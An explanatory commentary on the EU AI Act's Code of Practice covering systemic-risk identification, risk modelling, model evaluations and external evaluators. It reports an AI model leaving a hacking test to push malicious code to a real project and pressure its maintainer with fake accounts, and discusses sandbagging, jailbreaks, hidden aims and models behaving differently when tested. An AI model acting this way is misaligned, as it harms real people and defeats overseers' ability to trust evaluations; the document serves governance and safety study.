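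The Code also covers a model that the provider uses internally while preparing to release it, but the full assessment may come late. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary last updated in May 2026, reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. During such a period, Measure 1.2 expressly requires only the lighter-touch layer of assessment. Measure 4.2 seems to require more, because it allows a signatory to proceed with the "use" of a model only if the signatory finds the risks acceptable, and the glossary's definition of "use" includes its own use. A company can hardly make that finding without first identifying and analysing the risks. The Code doesn't explain how the two measures fit together.

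The hardest case is a separate model that the company never intends to release. Pistillo calls it an open question whether the Act covers internal deployment, and gives arguments on both sides.

The argument against applying the Act to models used only inside a company rests mainly on Article 2, which applies the Act to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market. For AI systems, the article also covers "putting into service", which can mean a company's own use, but it doesn't mention this for models. A model that never leaves the company would therefore seem not to be placed on the market. The exclusion in Article 3(63) for research and prototyping supports this reading.

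The argument that the Act covers models used internally depends on Recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. A model needs tools, computing power and access to data to do much useful work inside a company, and adding these generally makes it part of an AI system. Pistillo finds this argument more persuasive than reading "placing on the market" to cover internal use directly. He adds that if the Act did not cover these models, it would oddly apply to weaker AI systems used internally but not to the general-purpose models most likely to pose systemic risk.

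Recital 97 exempts some models used purely for internal processes, but it states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, likewise limits the exemption to models without systemic risk. The Commission's 2025 guidelines repeat the rule about models built into a provider's own systems. They also count a model as placed on the market if the provider uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU.

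The case for coverage is probably stronger than the case against it when a company uses a model across its business in Europe. It is weaker for a pure research model like the one OpenAI described. Kwon and Casper argue that using AI to speed up commercial model development doesn't qualify for the Act's exemption in Article 2(6), which covers only AI developed and used solely for scientific research and development. But the exclusion in Article 3(63) doesn't contain the word "scientific", so their argument may not apply to it. The case for coverage is also weaker for a model that runs only in California for Californian staff, because it has little obvious connection to the EU market. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

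When a signatory must complete the full assessment depends on whether internal use counts as release. If Recital 97 brings the model within the Act, putting it into service internally counts as release, so the company must complete the assessment beforehand and must give the AI Office a Model Report. If internal use does not count, Kwon and Casper expect the AI Office to see mainly the company's Framework and reports of serious incidents after they happen.

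## How does a provider identify systemic risks and describe how they could happen?

In a full assessment, the provider first lists the systemic risks that the model poses and develops scenarios for how each could happen. The provider identifies some of these risks itself, but the list must always include four others, which is why *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes those four as a "mandatory floor".

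### Searching for systemic risks

Under Measure 2.1, the provider lists possible systemic risks, analyses the nature and sources of each, and keeps the ones that are systemic.

Possible systemic risks fall into five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code gives examples that the provider must draw on, including major accidents, damage to public mental health, loss of privacy, concentration of power and risks to "non-human welfare". The provider must also consider serious incidents and near misses, what it knows about similar models, and relevant information from the AI Office or the panel of scientific experts.

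The provider then checks each candidate for three essential characteristics, which are simply the three parts of the Act's definition of systemic risk: specificity to high-impact capabilities, impact on the EU market and spread at scale. Six contributing characteristics also inform the decision:

- the risk grows with the model's capabilities;
- it grows with the model's reach;
- it can materialise quickly, perhaps before anyone can respond;
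- it can set off other systemic risks or a chain reaction;
- the damage is hard or impossible to reverse;
- a few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

The Code doesn't specify how many of these six characteristics a risk needs. The legal definition contains only the first three characteristics, so a risk with those three and none of the six would presumably still be systemic.

The provider also considers where each risk comes from. The Code lists 14 capabilities (such as long-term planning), 10 propensities, meaning things a model tends to do (such as deceiving people), and 13 affordances and other circumstances (such as access to tools or the number of users). The list is open-ended, so a provider can't dismiss a risk just because the Code doesn't list its source.

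Suppose a provider is considering two candidate risks. In the first, a small group inside a government uses thousands of copies of the model to do work that would otherwise need the cooperation of thousands of officials. Weaker models couldn't do that work, and the result might be very hard to undo, so the provider would probably keep this risk on its list. In the second, employers across Europe use the model to screen job applications, and it discriminates against older applicants. The harm could spread widely, but a much weaker model could discriminate in the same way, so the provider could argue that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities and drop it.

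Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) object to this kind of result in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, arguing that large-scale discrimination and false statements can destabilise institutions whether or not the model is among the most advanced. They add that finance researchers look for systemic risk in the interactions between institutions, whereas the AI Act ties it to the capabilities of single models. Ten mediocre models that all make the same mistake could therefore do systemic damage without any of them being classified as a model with systemic risk.

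This is a good objection to the Act, but the Code can't widen the Act's definition. How much the definition excludes depends on whether "specific" covers only risks that no weaker model poses, or also risks that become much worse as capabilities improve. The stricter reading would cast doubt even on harmful manipulation, because *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found in experiments that GPT-4o, which newer models have long overtaken, could already change people's political opinions. The Code avoids this argument for the four specified risks by requiring providers to identify them as systemic.

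### The four specified risks

The choice of these four caused a dispute during the drafting. The Code defines them as follows:

| Risk | What it covers | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Enabling attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials | Making it much easier for malicious actors to design, obtain or use them, or greatly increasing the potential impact |
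| Loss of control | Humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Possible causes such as misalignment with human intent, deception, self-replication, power-seeking, and a model improving AI on its own |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure | Making such attacks much easier or more damaging, for instance by finding software flaws automatically |
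| Harmful manipulation | Enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | Much stronger persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, particularly over several exchanges and where people can't reasonably detect the influence |

Loss of control can happen without an attacker, but for CBRN and cyber offence, the provider has to compare what attackers can do with and without the model. A model that repeats a chemistry textbook adds little, because attackers already have the textbook.

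Harmful manipulation has the least clear boundary. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The Code lists persuasion as a means of manipulation, but an honest argument that changes someone's mind is hard to describe as a "distortion". A provider therefore has to decide whether to measure how persuasive its model is or how well it deceives people. Most published experiments measure persuasiveness.

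### From a scenario to an estimate

Measure 2.2 is a single sentence that requires "appropriate" scenarios for each identified risk but leaves their number and level of detail to the provider. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) suggests choosing scenarios by combining an actor, a target and a method of attack. One scenario might be a criminal gang that attacks small hospitals with ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays).

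Measure 3.1 then requires the provider to gather model-independent information, which is evidence that isn't tied to a particular model. The Code suggests eight ways to gather it, including literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts, expert panels and public surveys. In the hospital scenario, the provider would want to know how many such attacks already happen each year, because it can't estimate how much the model adds without that baseline.

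Under Measure 3.3, the provider models the risk by working out the pathways from the model to the harm. CSET notes that the steps of the risk assessment inform each other. The provider uses the pathways to decide which capabilities to test, then uses the results of the model evaluations to estimate the risk.

The provider must use risk modelling methods that are at least state of the art, which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports no consensus on what counts as best practice or state of the art. As long as experts disagree, the AI Office would struggle to fault a provider for choosing one serious method over another, although it could fault a provider that described no pathway to harm at all.

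Finally, Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of the probability and severity of the harm. It permits quite different forms:

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Score in words | "moderate" or "critical" |
| Matrix in words | "probability: unlikely" × "impact: high" |
| Matrix in numbers | "X-Y%" × "X-Y EUR damage" |
| Probability distribution | No example in the Code. An invented one: a 10% chance of damage above €100 million a year and a 1% chance of damage above €1 billion |

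If a provider entered a probability of 1–5% and damage of €100 million–€1 billion in the numerical matrix (invented numbers), the expected damage would be between €1 million and €50 million. That range is wide, but a reader can dispute each of the four figures, whereas nobody can check a rating of "moderate" unless the provider defines it.

A score can also depend heavily on how the provider calculates it. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) sorted 19 public benchmarks under the four specified risks and scored 18 models. The scores fell by 14 to 37 points when the team used worst-case results instead of averages. Such scores are useful evidence, but they aren't yet estimates in the sense of Measure 3.4, because they don't show how likely the harm is or how bad it would be.

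### Harmful manipulation from start to finish

The provider and country in this example are invented, and so are all numbers that don't come from a named study. The country is about to hold a referendum on an economic policy, and 5 million people will vote.

The provider writes two scenarios. In the first, a foreign group uses the model to run messaging accounts that pose as local volunteers and argue with voters by text. In the second, the group gains influence over a popular chatbot built on the model and makes it argue for one side whenever a user brings up the policy.

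**Pathway.** Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, use an older distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. The provider adds what has to happen before and after:

1. The group gets access to the model and gets around its safeguards.
2. Voters receive the argument.
3. Some of them accept it.
4. They still hold the new view on voting day.
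5. Enough votes change to reverse the result.

The best evidence on step 3 comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with an AI or a human, without being told which. The AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. In the fourth, relative to a control group, the AI raised more than three times as much for charity as canvassers did.

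The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of its arguments. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and it lost its lead over the debaters when the researchers limited it to human speed and length. Whether the claims were true made little difference. This suggests that a safeguard against false statements wouldn't remove the risk, while a limit on message length might reduce it.

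Other evidence also supports a high estimate. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on political behaviour as well as opinions. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that seven frontier models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least, so the provider can't assume another company's results apply to its own model.

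The evidence on steps 2 and 4 is more reassuring. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the open conversation moved it by 21. The team concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because people rarely choose to have a chatbot argue with them.

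The effects also fade. In the *Levers* experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

**Estimate.** The provider can now put rough numbers on both scenarios. It assumes that the text conversations take place a month before the vote.

| | Text messages | Altered chatbot |
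|---|---|---|
| People who receive the argument (invented) | 50,000 | 2 million |
| Net share who change sides (Velez and colleagues) | 21% | 1% |
| Share of the effect left on voting day | 40% (*Levers*) | 100% (assumed) |
| Votes changed | 4,200 | 20,000 |
| Change in the margin, at two votes per person | 8,400 votes, or 0.17 points | 40,000 votes, or 0.8 points |
| Chance that a group gets this far (invented) | 6% | 0.5% |
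| Chance that the result is close enough to reverse (invented) | 1% | 5% |
| Chance of a reversed result | 0.06% | 0.025% |

The altered chatbot changes more votes despite its tiny effect on each person, because it reaches forty times as many people. But if the provider had also applied the 21% from the open conversations to the chatbot, it would have estimated that the margin would change by about 17 points, enough to reverse most referendums. The choice of study therefore affects the estimate here far more than a modest improvement in the model would.

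Together, the two scenarios give a chance of roughly 0.085% per referendum. If the EU held ten comparable votes a year, the annual chance would be a little under 1%. The provider might report this as "0.1–5% a year" to allow for uncertainty in its guesses, or as "probability: unlikely" × "impact: high".

The least certain estimate is the probability that a group gets this far. CBS News reported in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (October 2026) that campaigns were experimenting with AI texting, sometimes to persuade voters, so the method is practical. But Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that persuasion this powerful should be visible in the real world by now, and that there is no evidence of it. I think this lack of evidence should lower the estimate somewhat, though less for a secret operation than for an open campaign, because a successful secret operation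 would leave few traces.

The calculation counts only a reversed referendum as harm, but the Code's definition covers the distortion of beliefs itself. Under that definition, covertly targeting 2 million people could be serious even if the result stayed the same. There is no obvious way to express either harm in euros. None of these experiments tested the other half of the definition, the manipulation of high-stakes decision-makers such as ministers or central bankers.

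### Can a provider put useful numbers on these risks?

The calculation above is a crude version of the method that Murray and colleagues propose. They designed it for all four specified risks but have tested it mainly on cyber offence. It has six steps:

1. Choose representative scenarios.
2. Break each one down into factors that can be estimated.
3. Estimate the factors for attackers who use little or no AI.
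4. Choose indicators of AI capability, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change as the scores rise.
6. Combine the answers into an estimate of the total risk.

For cyberattacks, the basic formula is:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose, using invented figures, that 200 gangs each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success causes €500,000 in damage. The expected damage is €50 million a year. If AI raises these figures to 250 gangs, 12 attempts, 7% and €600,000, the expected damage rises to €126 million a year. That is about 2.5 times as much, although no factor grew by more than 40%. A provider that looked at each factor separately could easily miss the size of the increase.

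Because nobody knows the true values, each expert gives a best guess and a range. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws random values from these ranges many times and multiplies them. The result is a distribution that shows, for instance, the chance that the damage exceeds €1 billion.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine human experts provided estimates for one of them, a ransomware attack on smaller companies. That attack required up to 50 estimates from each expert, so the team used a language model playing five different experts to cover all nine attacks. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 increased the estimated damage, with the largest increase for phishing (tricking people with fake messages).

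The simulated experts' probability estimates differed from the humans' by 6% on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these gaps multiplied, the two groups' estimates of how much AI increases the total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The team recommends against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

That is a large part of the case against such numbers. Jackson and colleagues add that engineers can list most of the ways a nuclear reactor might fail, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose model. Data on real attacks is sparse, and as attackers adopt AI, it will become harder to find out what they could have done without it. Most current risk models also treat their factors as independent, usually without good reason. Two safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will both fail 1% of the time if their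 failures are independent, but 10% of the time if the same trick defeats both.

The main reply is that describing a risk in words leaves the same uncertainty and makes it harder to see. Two experts might agree that AI "significantly" increases the risk when one means by 20% and the other means tenfold. Once they write down numbers, they can find which factor they disagree about and look for evidence on it. A numerical prediction, such as a tenfold increase in damage, can also turn out to be wrong, and the provider can learn from the error.

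I find this convincing as a reason to build risk models, but it doesn't justify releasing an AI model because the estimated total is low. The total could be off by a factor of ten, so it is probably the least useful part of the exercise. The pathway and the list of disputed factors are more useful, and a provider can produce both even if it reports its final estimate in words rather than numbers.

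The Code allows a provider to express a risk estimate as a single word, since "moderate" is one of its own examples. But Measure 3.4 also requires estimation methods that are at least state of the art. A worked-out numerical method now exists for cyber offence, so a provider that offers only a word for that risk may eventually have to explain why. A one-word estimate will be much easier to defend for manipulation and loss of control.

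## What must model evaluations measure, and how well must they be done?

Measure 3.2 requires signatories to run model evaluations for every systemic risk they identify. Depending on the risk, these evaluations measure the model's capabilities, propensities, affordances or effects. They must be at least state of the art and cover the modalities relevant to the risk, such as text or images. For example, if a model can read photographs of laboratory equipment, a biology test that uses only text leaves out part of the risk.

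Appendix 3 sets the quality standard for evaluations in a full assessment.

### The methods

Measure 3.2 names eight kinds of evaluation as examples, and the provider picks whichever suit the model and the risk.

| Method | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Q&A sets | The model answers questions with known answers, for instance about handling viruses |
| Benchmarks | The model takes a standard test, so that its score can be compared with other models' scores |
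| Task-based evaluations | The model does a whole job, such as breaking into a practice network |
| Red-teaming and other adversarial testing | Testers try to make the model misbehave |
| Human uplift studies | Some people attempt a task with the model and others without it |
| Model organisms | Researchers deliberately train a model to have a flaw, such as a hidden aim, so that they can study it |
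| Simulations | The model acts in an artificial setting, such as an invented company |
| Proxy evaluations for classified materials | Testers use harmless stand-ins for secret information, such as weapon designs |

A Q&A set can show whether a model correctly answers questions about growing a virus, but only an uplift study shows whether those answers help a novice in a laboratory.

The Code requires open-ended testing for every risk. Testers explore the model without a fixed list of tasks, looking for unexpected behaviour and the limits of its abilities. For example, they might give it an email account and a vague assignment, then read everything it did. Fixed tests mostly reveal problems that their designers anticipated. The Code sets no minimum amount of open-ended testing, so a provider could probably satisfy the wording with quite little.

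### Three tests of rigour

Appendix 3.1 requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

Internal validity means the result is as accurate as possible within the test. Suppose a model solves 10 of 20 hacking tasks. With so few tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%, so the provider can't tell whether the model has passed a threshold of 60%. If it solves 250 of 500 tasks, the range narrows to 46–54%. Extra tasks don't help if the model was trained on the solutions, so the Code's glossary also recommends keeping test data out of training. It recommends repeating tests under different conditions and reading the transcripts as well.

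External validity means that a test's results accurately indicate what the model does outside the test. A model might break into a practice network that nobody is watching but fail on a real one, where staff would notice and shut it out. Conversely, an hour-long test may understate what the model could do in a week. Providers can document how the test differs from real conditions and use several test environments.

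Reproducibility means that others get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A second team might repeat the hacking test and get 35% instead of 50%, because the first team left out every run that crashed. Nobody could find that mistake without the code and the full records.

Reproducibility can conflict with internal validity, because a public test may end up in the next model's training data. The glossary's way around this is to give the test data and code securely to the AI Office instead of publishing them.

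### Bringing out what the model can do

A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. If a model breaks into a practice network in 10% of its attempts, a provider that allows one attempt per network would report a 10% success rate. An attacker who can try 20 times would get in about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9^20) if the attempts are independent.

Appendix 3.2 therefore requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation. The provider might give the model more computing power, better tools or better prompts, or train it further on the task. At a minimum, its elicitation must match:

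- the abilities of the misuse actors in the relevant risk scenario;
- the way people are expected to use the model, including the tools and software around it.

The misuse actor in the previous section's hospital scenario was a criminal gang. If such a gang could write its own software around the model and run it for days, the provider must do at least the same when testing. The scenarios therefore influence how hard the provider must test. A provider that described only unskilled amateurs would have an easier minimum to meet, but it would still have to use state-of-the-art elicitation, which limits what it could gain this way.

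The provider determines the expected use from the products it is planning or considering for the model. It must also consider products that use similar models, if it knows of them and can't rule out that its own model will be used in a similar way. For example, a provider would probably not meet this requirement if it tested one copy of its model at a time while customers ran a hundred copies of a rival's similar model together.

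Elicitation must also minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability). The Code suggests fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, as one technique. If a model's score rises sharply after fine-tuning on a few correct solutions, the model may well have had the ability beforehand.

### Attacking the safeguards

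The provider must also test its safety mitigations, and the more its decision to accept a risk depends on a mitigation, the more thorough the testing must be. If it accepts the biological weapons risk only because a filter blocks dangerous questions, it has to try thoroughly to get past that filter. If the model is too weak to help anyone build a weapon, a brief check of the filter may be enough.

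Model evaluations must include attacks such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) and fine-tuning that stops the model from refusing requests. The right attack depends on how the provider releases the model. If the weights can be downloaded, anyone can retrain the model and run it without the provider's filters, so evaluators would learn little about the risk from testing those filters.

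Appendix 3.3 also requires the provider to consider how likely a safeguard is to become less effective. A filter that stops every known jailbreak in May might fail in June if someone publishes a new one.

### Who does the testing, and with what?

An evaluation team needs both technical skill and knowledge of the particular risk. The Code gives three indications that a tester is qualified: they have a relevant PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience; they have developed a published and well-regarded evaluation method; or they have worked for three years in a directly relevant field. The Code treats these as indications rather than requirements, which is sensible because some of the best testers have no doctorate.

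The evaluation team must have adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally), its chains of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and the version with the fewest safeguards. A tester with only the public version might mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. The team also needs enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can fix bugs that lower the scores.

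The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of appropriate evaluation time for most risks and methods. This covers designing or adapting the tests, running them and analysing the results. For a model released on 1 June 2027, testers would need access by 4 May, ignoring public holidays, and earlier if the provider wants time to act on the findings. A provider could allow less time, but it would have to explain why that was adequate.

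### When must outsiders test the model?

Internal testing is not enough on its own. For each systemic risk, Appendix 3.5 requires the provider to have independent external evaluators test the model too, with two exceptions:

- the model counts as similarly safe or safer than an accepted reference model for that risk;
- the provider has searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, has promptly notified the evaluators it identified, and has still failed to appoint anyone qualified.

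A provider that uses the exception for a failed search for external evaluators must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A provider could abuse the exception by offering terms that no serious evaluator would accept. However, the Code requires it to give external evaluators the same adequate access, information, time and resources as internal teams, so the AI Office would have grounds to examine the terms.

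External evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and proper information security. They must also agree to protect confidential information if they need access to it. The provider may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without their express permission. Otherwise it could learn which questions they ask and prepare the model for them.

Independence is harder to define. The glossary rules out any "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the provider. Because the provider appoints the evaluators, this is more naturally read as forbidding reliance on the provider's payments than as forbidding payment altogether. On that reading, an evaluator that earns 5% of its income from one AI company would qualify and one that earns 70% would not, though the Code gives no figure.

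The AI Office wants to settle such questions with a scoring system. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the AI Office presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026. The experts were broadly positive but raised concerns and suggested criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The AI Office's report, published on 21 October, treats both independence and qualifications as crucial. Evaluators should know the risk, be skilled at testing and be free from the provider's influence. The report gives the AI Office's current views, which may change as the field develops. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) says the requirements apply to evaluators hired by providers, not to experts the Commission may appoint itself.

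*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes further safeguards. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. The paper also calls for research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

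A paper by Brundage and colleagues suggests that the Code's access requirements are ambitious. In January 2026, most outside assessments of AI still relied on public information and publicly available products. The paper defines four levels of assurance. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't yet feasible. An external evaluator under the Code therefore still has to trust the provider on some points, such as whether the model it tested is the one customers will get.

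Longer and deeper access might reduce that dependence. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026 invites experts to a workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluations, in which outsiders work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. The AI Office has asked what these evaluators should be able to see, what qualifications they need and on what grounds a company could delay or redact their findings. Embedded evaluators could notice problems that a four-week test would miss, but they might also grow close to the people they are supposed to scrutinise. The AI Office has raised the idea of rotating individual evaluators, which would help reduce that risk.

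### Monitoring after release

Testing before release can't show how millions of people will use a model. Measure 3.5 therefore requires providers to keep gathering information about a model while it is on the market. They use this information to judge whether a risk might have become unacceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update.

The European Commission lists 11 example monitoring methods, including user feedback, bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws), and searches of public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. Providers must take the list into account but don't have to use every method. They must also monitor the model in any of their own products built on it, such as a chatbot.

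The provider must also give an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to:

- the most capable version on the market for the risk in question;
- its chains of thought, if available;
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards.

This duty does not apply if the model is similarly safe or safer. Otherwise the provider must publish its criteria for choosing among applicants, and it can admit fewer people to the version without safeguards than to the public one. "Adequate" is vague enough that one provider could admit three researchers and another three hundred, and both could claim to comply.

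The access would be of little use if a company could sue researchers over embarrassing findings. Measure 3.5 therefore forbids providers from retaliating, legally or technically, against researchers who test a model or publish the results. To be protected, researchers must, among other conditions, not intentionally disrupt the service, create significant dangers to the public or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the provider's disclosure procedure, which can't delay publication by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary.

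Suppose a university team discovers that a model can persuade people not to shut it down, and tells the provider on 1 September 2027. The provider could normally delay publication of the finding until 13 October. It could ask for a longer delay if the details would help people cause serious harm. That is reasonable for instructions for making a weapon, but much harder to justify for a finding that would only cause bad publicity.

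The protection covers independent external evaluators who receive access, so it may not cover a hobbyist who finds a flaw in the public chatbot. Blocking a researcher's account would be technical retaliation, but it is less clear whether a provider could quietly reject that researcher's next application.

### Do suitable tests exist?

In August 2025, a month after the Commission published the Code, *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani et al., 2025) checked how well popular benchmarks cover the capabilities and propensities that the Code lists as sources of systemic risk. The team chose five widely used benchmarks after reviewing what OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google had published about their testing, and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam, for comparison. The six contain 194,955 questions, of which 115,700 come from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A language model sorted the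 questions into the Code's categories, and the team checked this method against 597 questions that human experts had labelled.

On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate (present false information as fact), and another 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None of the six benchmarks had questions about evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development, all of which are central to loss of control.

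These figures show that a provider can't rely on general benchmarks, but they don't show that providers had no better tests. The finding of "zero coverage" applies only to the six benchmarks, which all consist of questions and answers. Such tests are a poor way to find out whether a model can copy itself to another computer, and the corpus contains no tests in which a model carries out a long task with tools. The team also left out SecureBio, a biology test that its own survey found in use at OpenAI and Anthropic.

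The EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index, which Emmerson and colleagues released in September 2026, fills part of the gap. It includes a category for loss of control, and it scores models only on altered versions of public test questions, because models may have memorised the originals. The team took 1,188 items from the index's 19 benchmarks and changed each one in four ways, such as rewording or reframing it. They also placed each item in a simulated job, with invented documents, a conversation history and pressure to get the task done. Higher scores indicate safer behaviour.

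Anthropic's models averaged 73.5 out of 100, the highest of the nine providers, and Mistral's averaged 17.9, the lowest. The best average for harmful manipulation was 59.8, compared with 85.7 for CBRN weapons. Part of this difference may come from the tests, because manipulation was the category where the rewriting most often changed the harm being tested. Across all categories, a human reviewer found that 83% of the sampled rewrites preserved the original harm.

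The index mostly measures whether models behave safely, not how much harm they could do. It can show that a model refuses to help with an attack, but a provider also has to know how capable the model would be if someone removed its safeguards. Users can add a general intelligence measure to the score, but that doesn't test hacking or weapons skills. Emmerson and colleagues do not present the index as a complete measure of systemic risk or legal compliance.

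### Can good behaviour in a test prove that a model is safe?

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, May 2026) objects that behavioural tests, meaning tests of what a model outputs, cannot rule out a hidden dangerous aim. A model that hides such an aim whenever it is tested will produce the same results as a model without one, so neither better benchmarks nor more behavioural tests could tell the two apart.

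They accept behavioural tests as evidence that a model can do something, such as break into a network. They object to relying on these tests alone to claim that something is absent, such as hidden aims or deception, and want evidence from inside the model as well. One technique is a linear probe, a simple statistical tool trained to recognise a pattern in a model's activations. They cite an experiment in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

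The objection holds if a model recognises every test and always hides its aims, because a clean record would then be no evidence against a hidden aim. It is much weaker if the hiding is imperfect. A model that revealed a hidden aim in 2% of tests would have about a 0.004% chance (0.98^500) of getting through 500 independent tests without revealing it, so a clean record would be strong evidence against such an aim.

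Probes can also raise many false alarms when deception is rare. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, a probe that wrongly flags 1% of honest answers will raise about 100 false alarms for each deception it catches. Seth and Sankarapu accept that these methods are immature and that a model could produce a convincing probe result for the wrong reasons. They propose combining three kinds of internal evidence in a voluntary trial rather than making this a legal requirement.

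The objection also applies less to the Code than the paper's title suggests, because the Code requires providers to estimate risks and allow for uncertainty, not to prove that a model has no hidden aims. Testing teams can get access to activations where appropriate, so they can already use probes. But the Code doesn't require them to, and a provider could base its whole case on the model's good behaviour in tests.

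### Models that recognise tests

How much that matters depends on how often models recognise tests and behave differently because of it. In the best-documented case, in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reported that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

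AISI then replayed the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though Mythos 5 was a particularly clear case.

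Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but AISI found they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The lower attack rate fits both explanations. The improvement should carry over fully to real use if it came from training, but might not if the models behaved well because they noticed the test.

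Bad behaviour in a test is therefore more informative than good behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model reasoned that nothing was real. This seems right, because the maintainer in July was a real person and the model's mistaken belief did not protect them.

More realistic tests would help, but they can be dangerous. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests, which protects outsiders but removes some of the realism that external validity requires.

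Another approach is to measure how awareness of a test changes a model's behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post from November 2026, cheema (2026) examined Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had used tools that read the model's internal states and found that awareness of being tested influenced a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that the report gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A provider could find out by suppressing the internal signs of awareness and rerunning the tests. If the model then misbehaved more often, the original results would have understated the risk.

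## How does a provider decide that a risk is acceptable?

Under Commitment 4 of the Code, each signatory writes its own criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The Code doesn't set a maximum probability of disaster or list capabilities that are too dangerous to release.

### Dividing a risk into tiers

Under Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's text, the criteria normally take the form of systemic risk tiers. The tiers for each risk have to meet three conditions:

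- They describe what a model can do. The provider may add other measures, such as the model's propensities or a risk estimate.
- They are measurable.
- They include at least one tier that the model has not reached.

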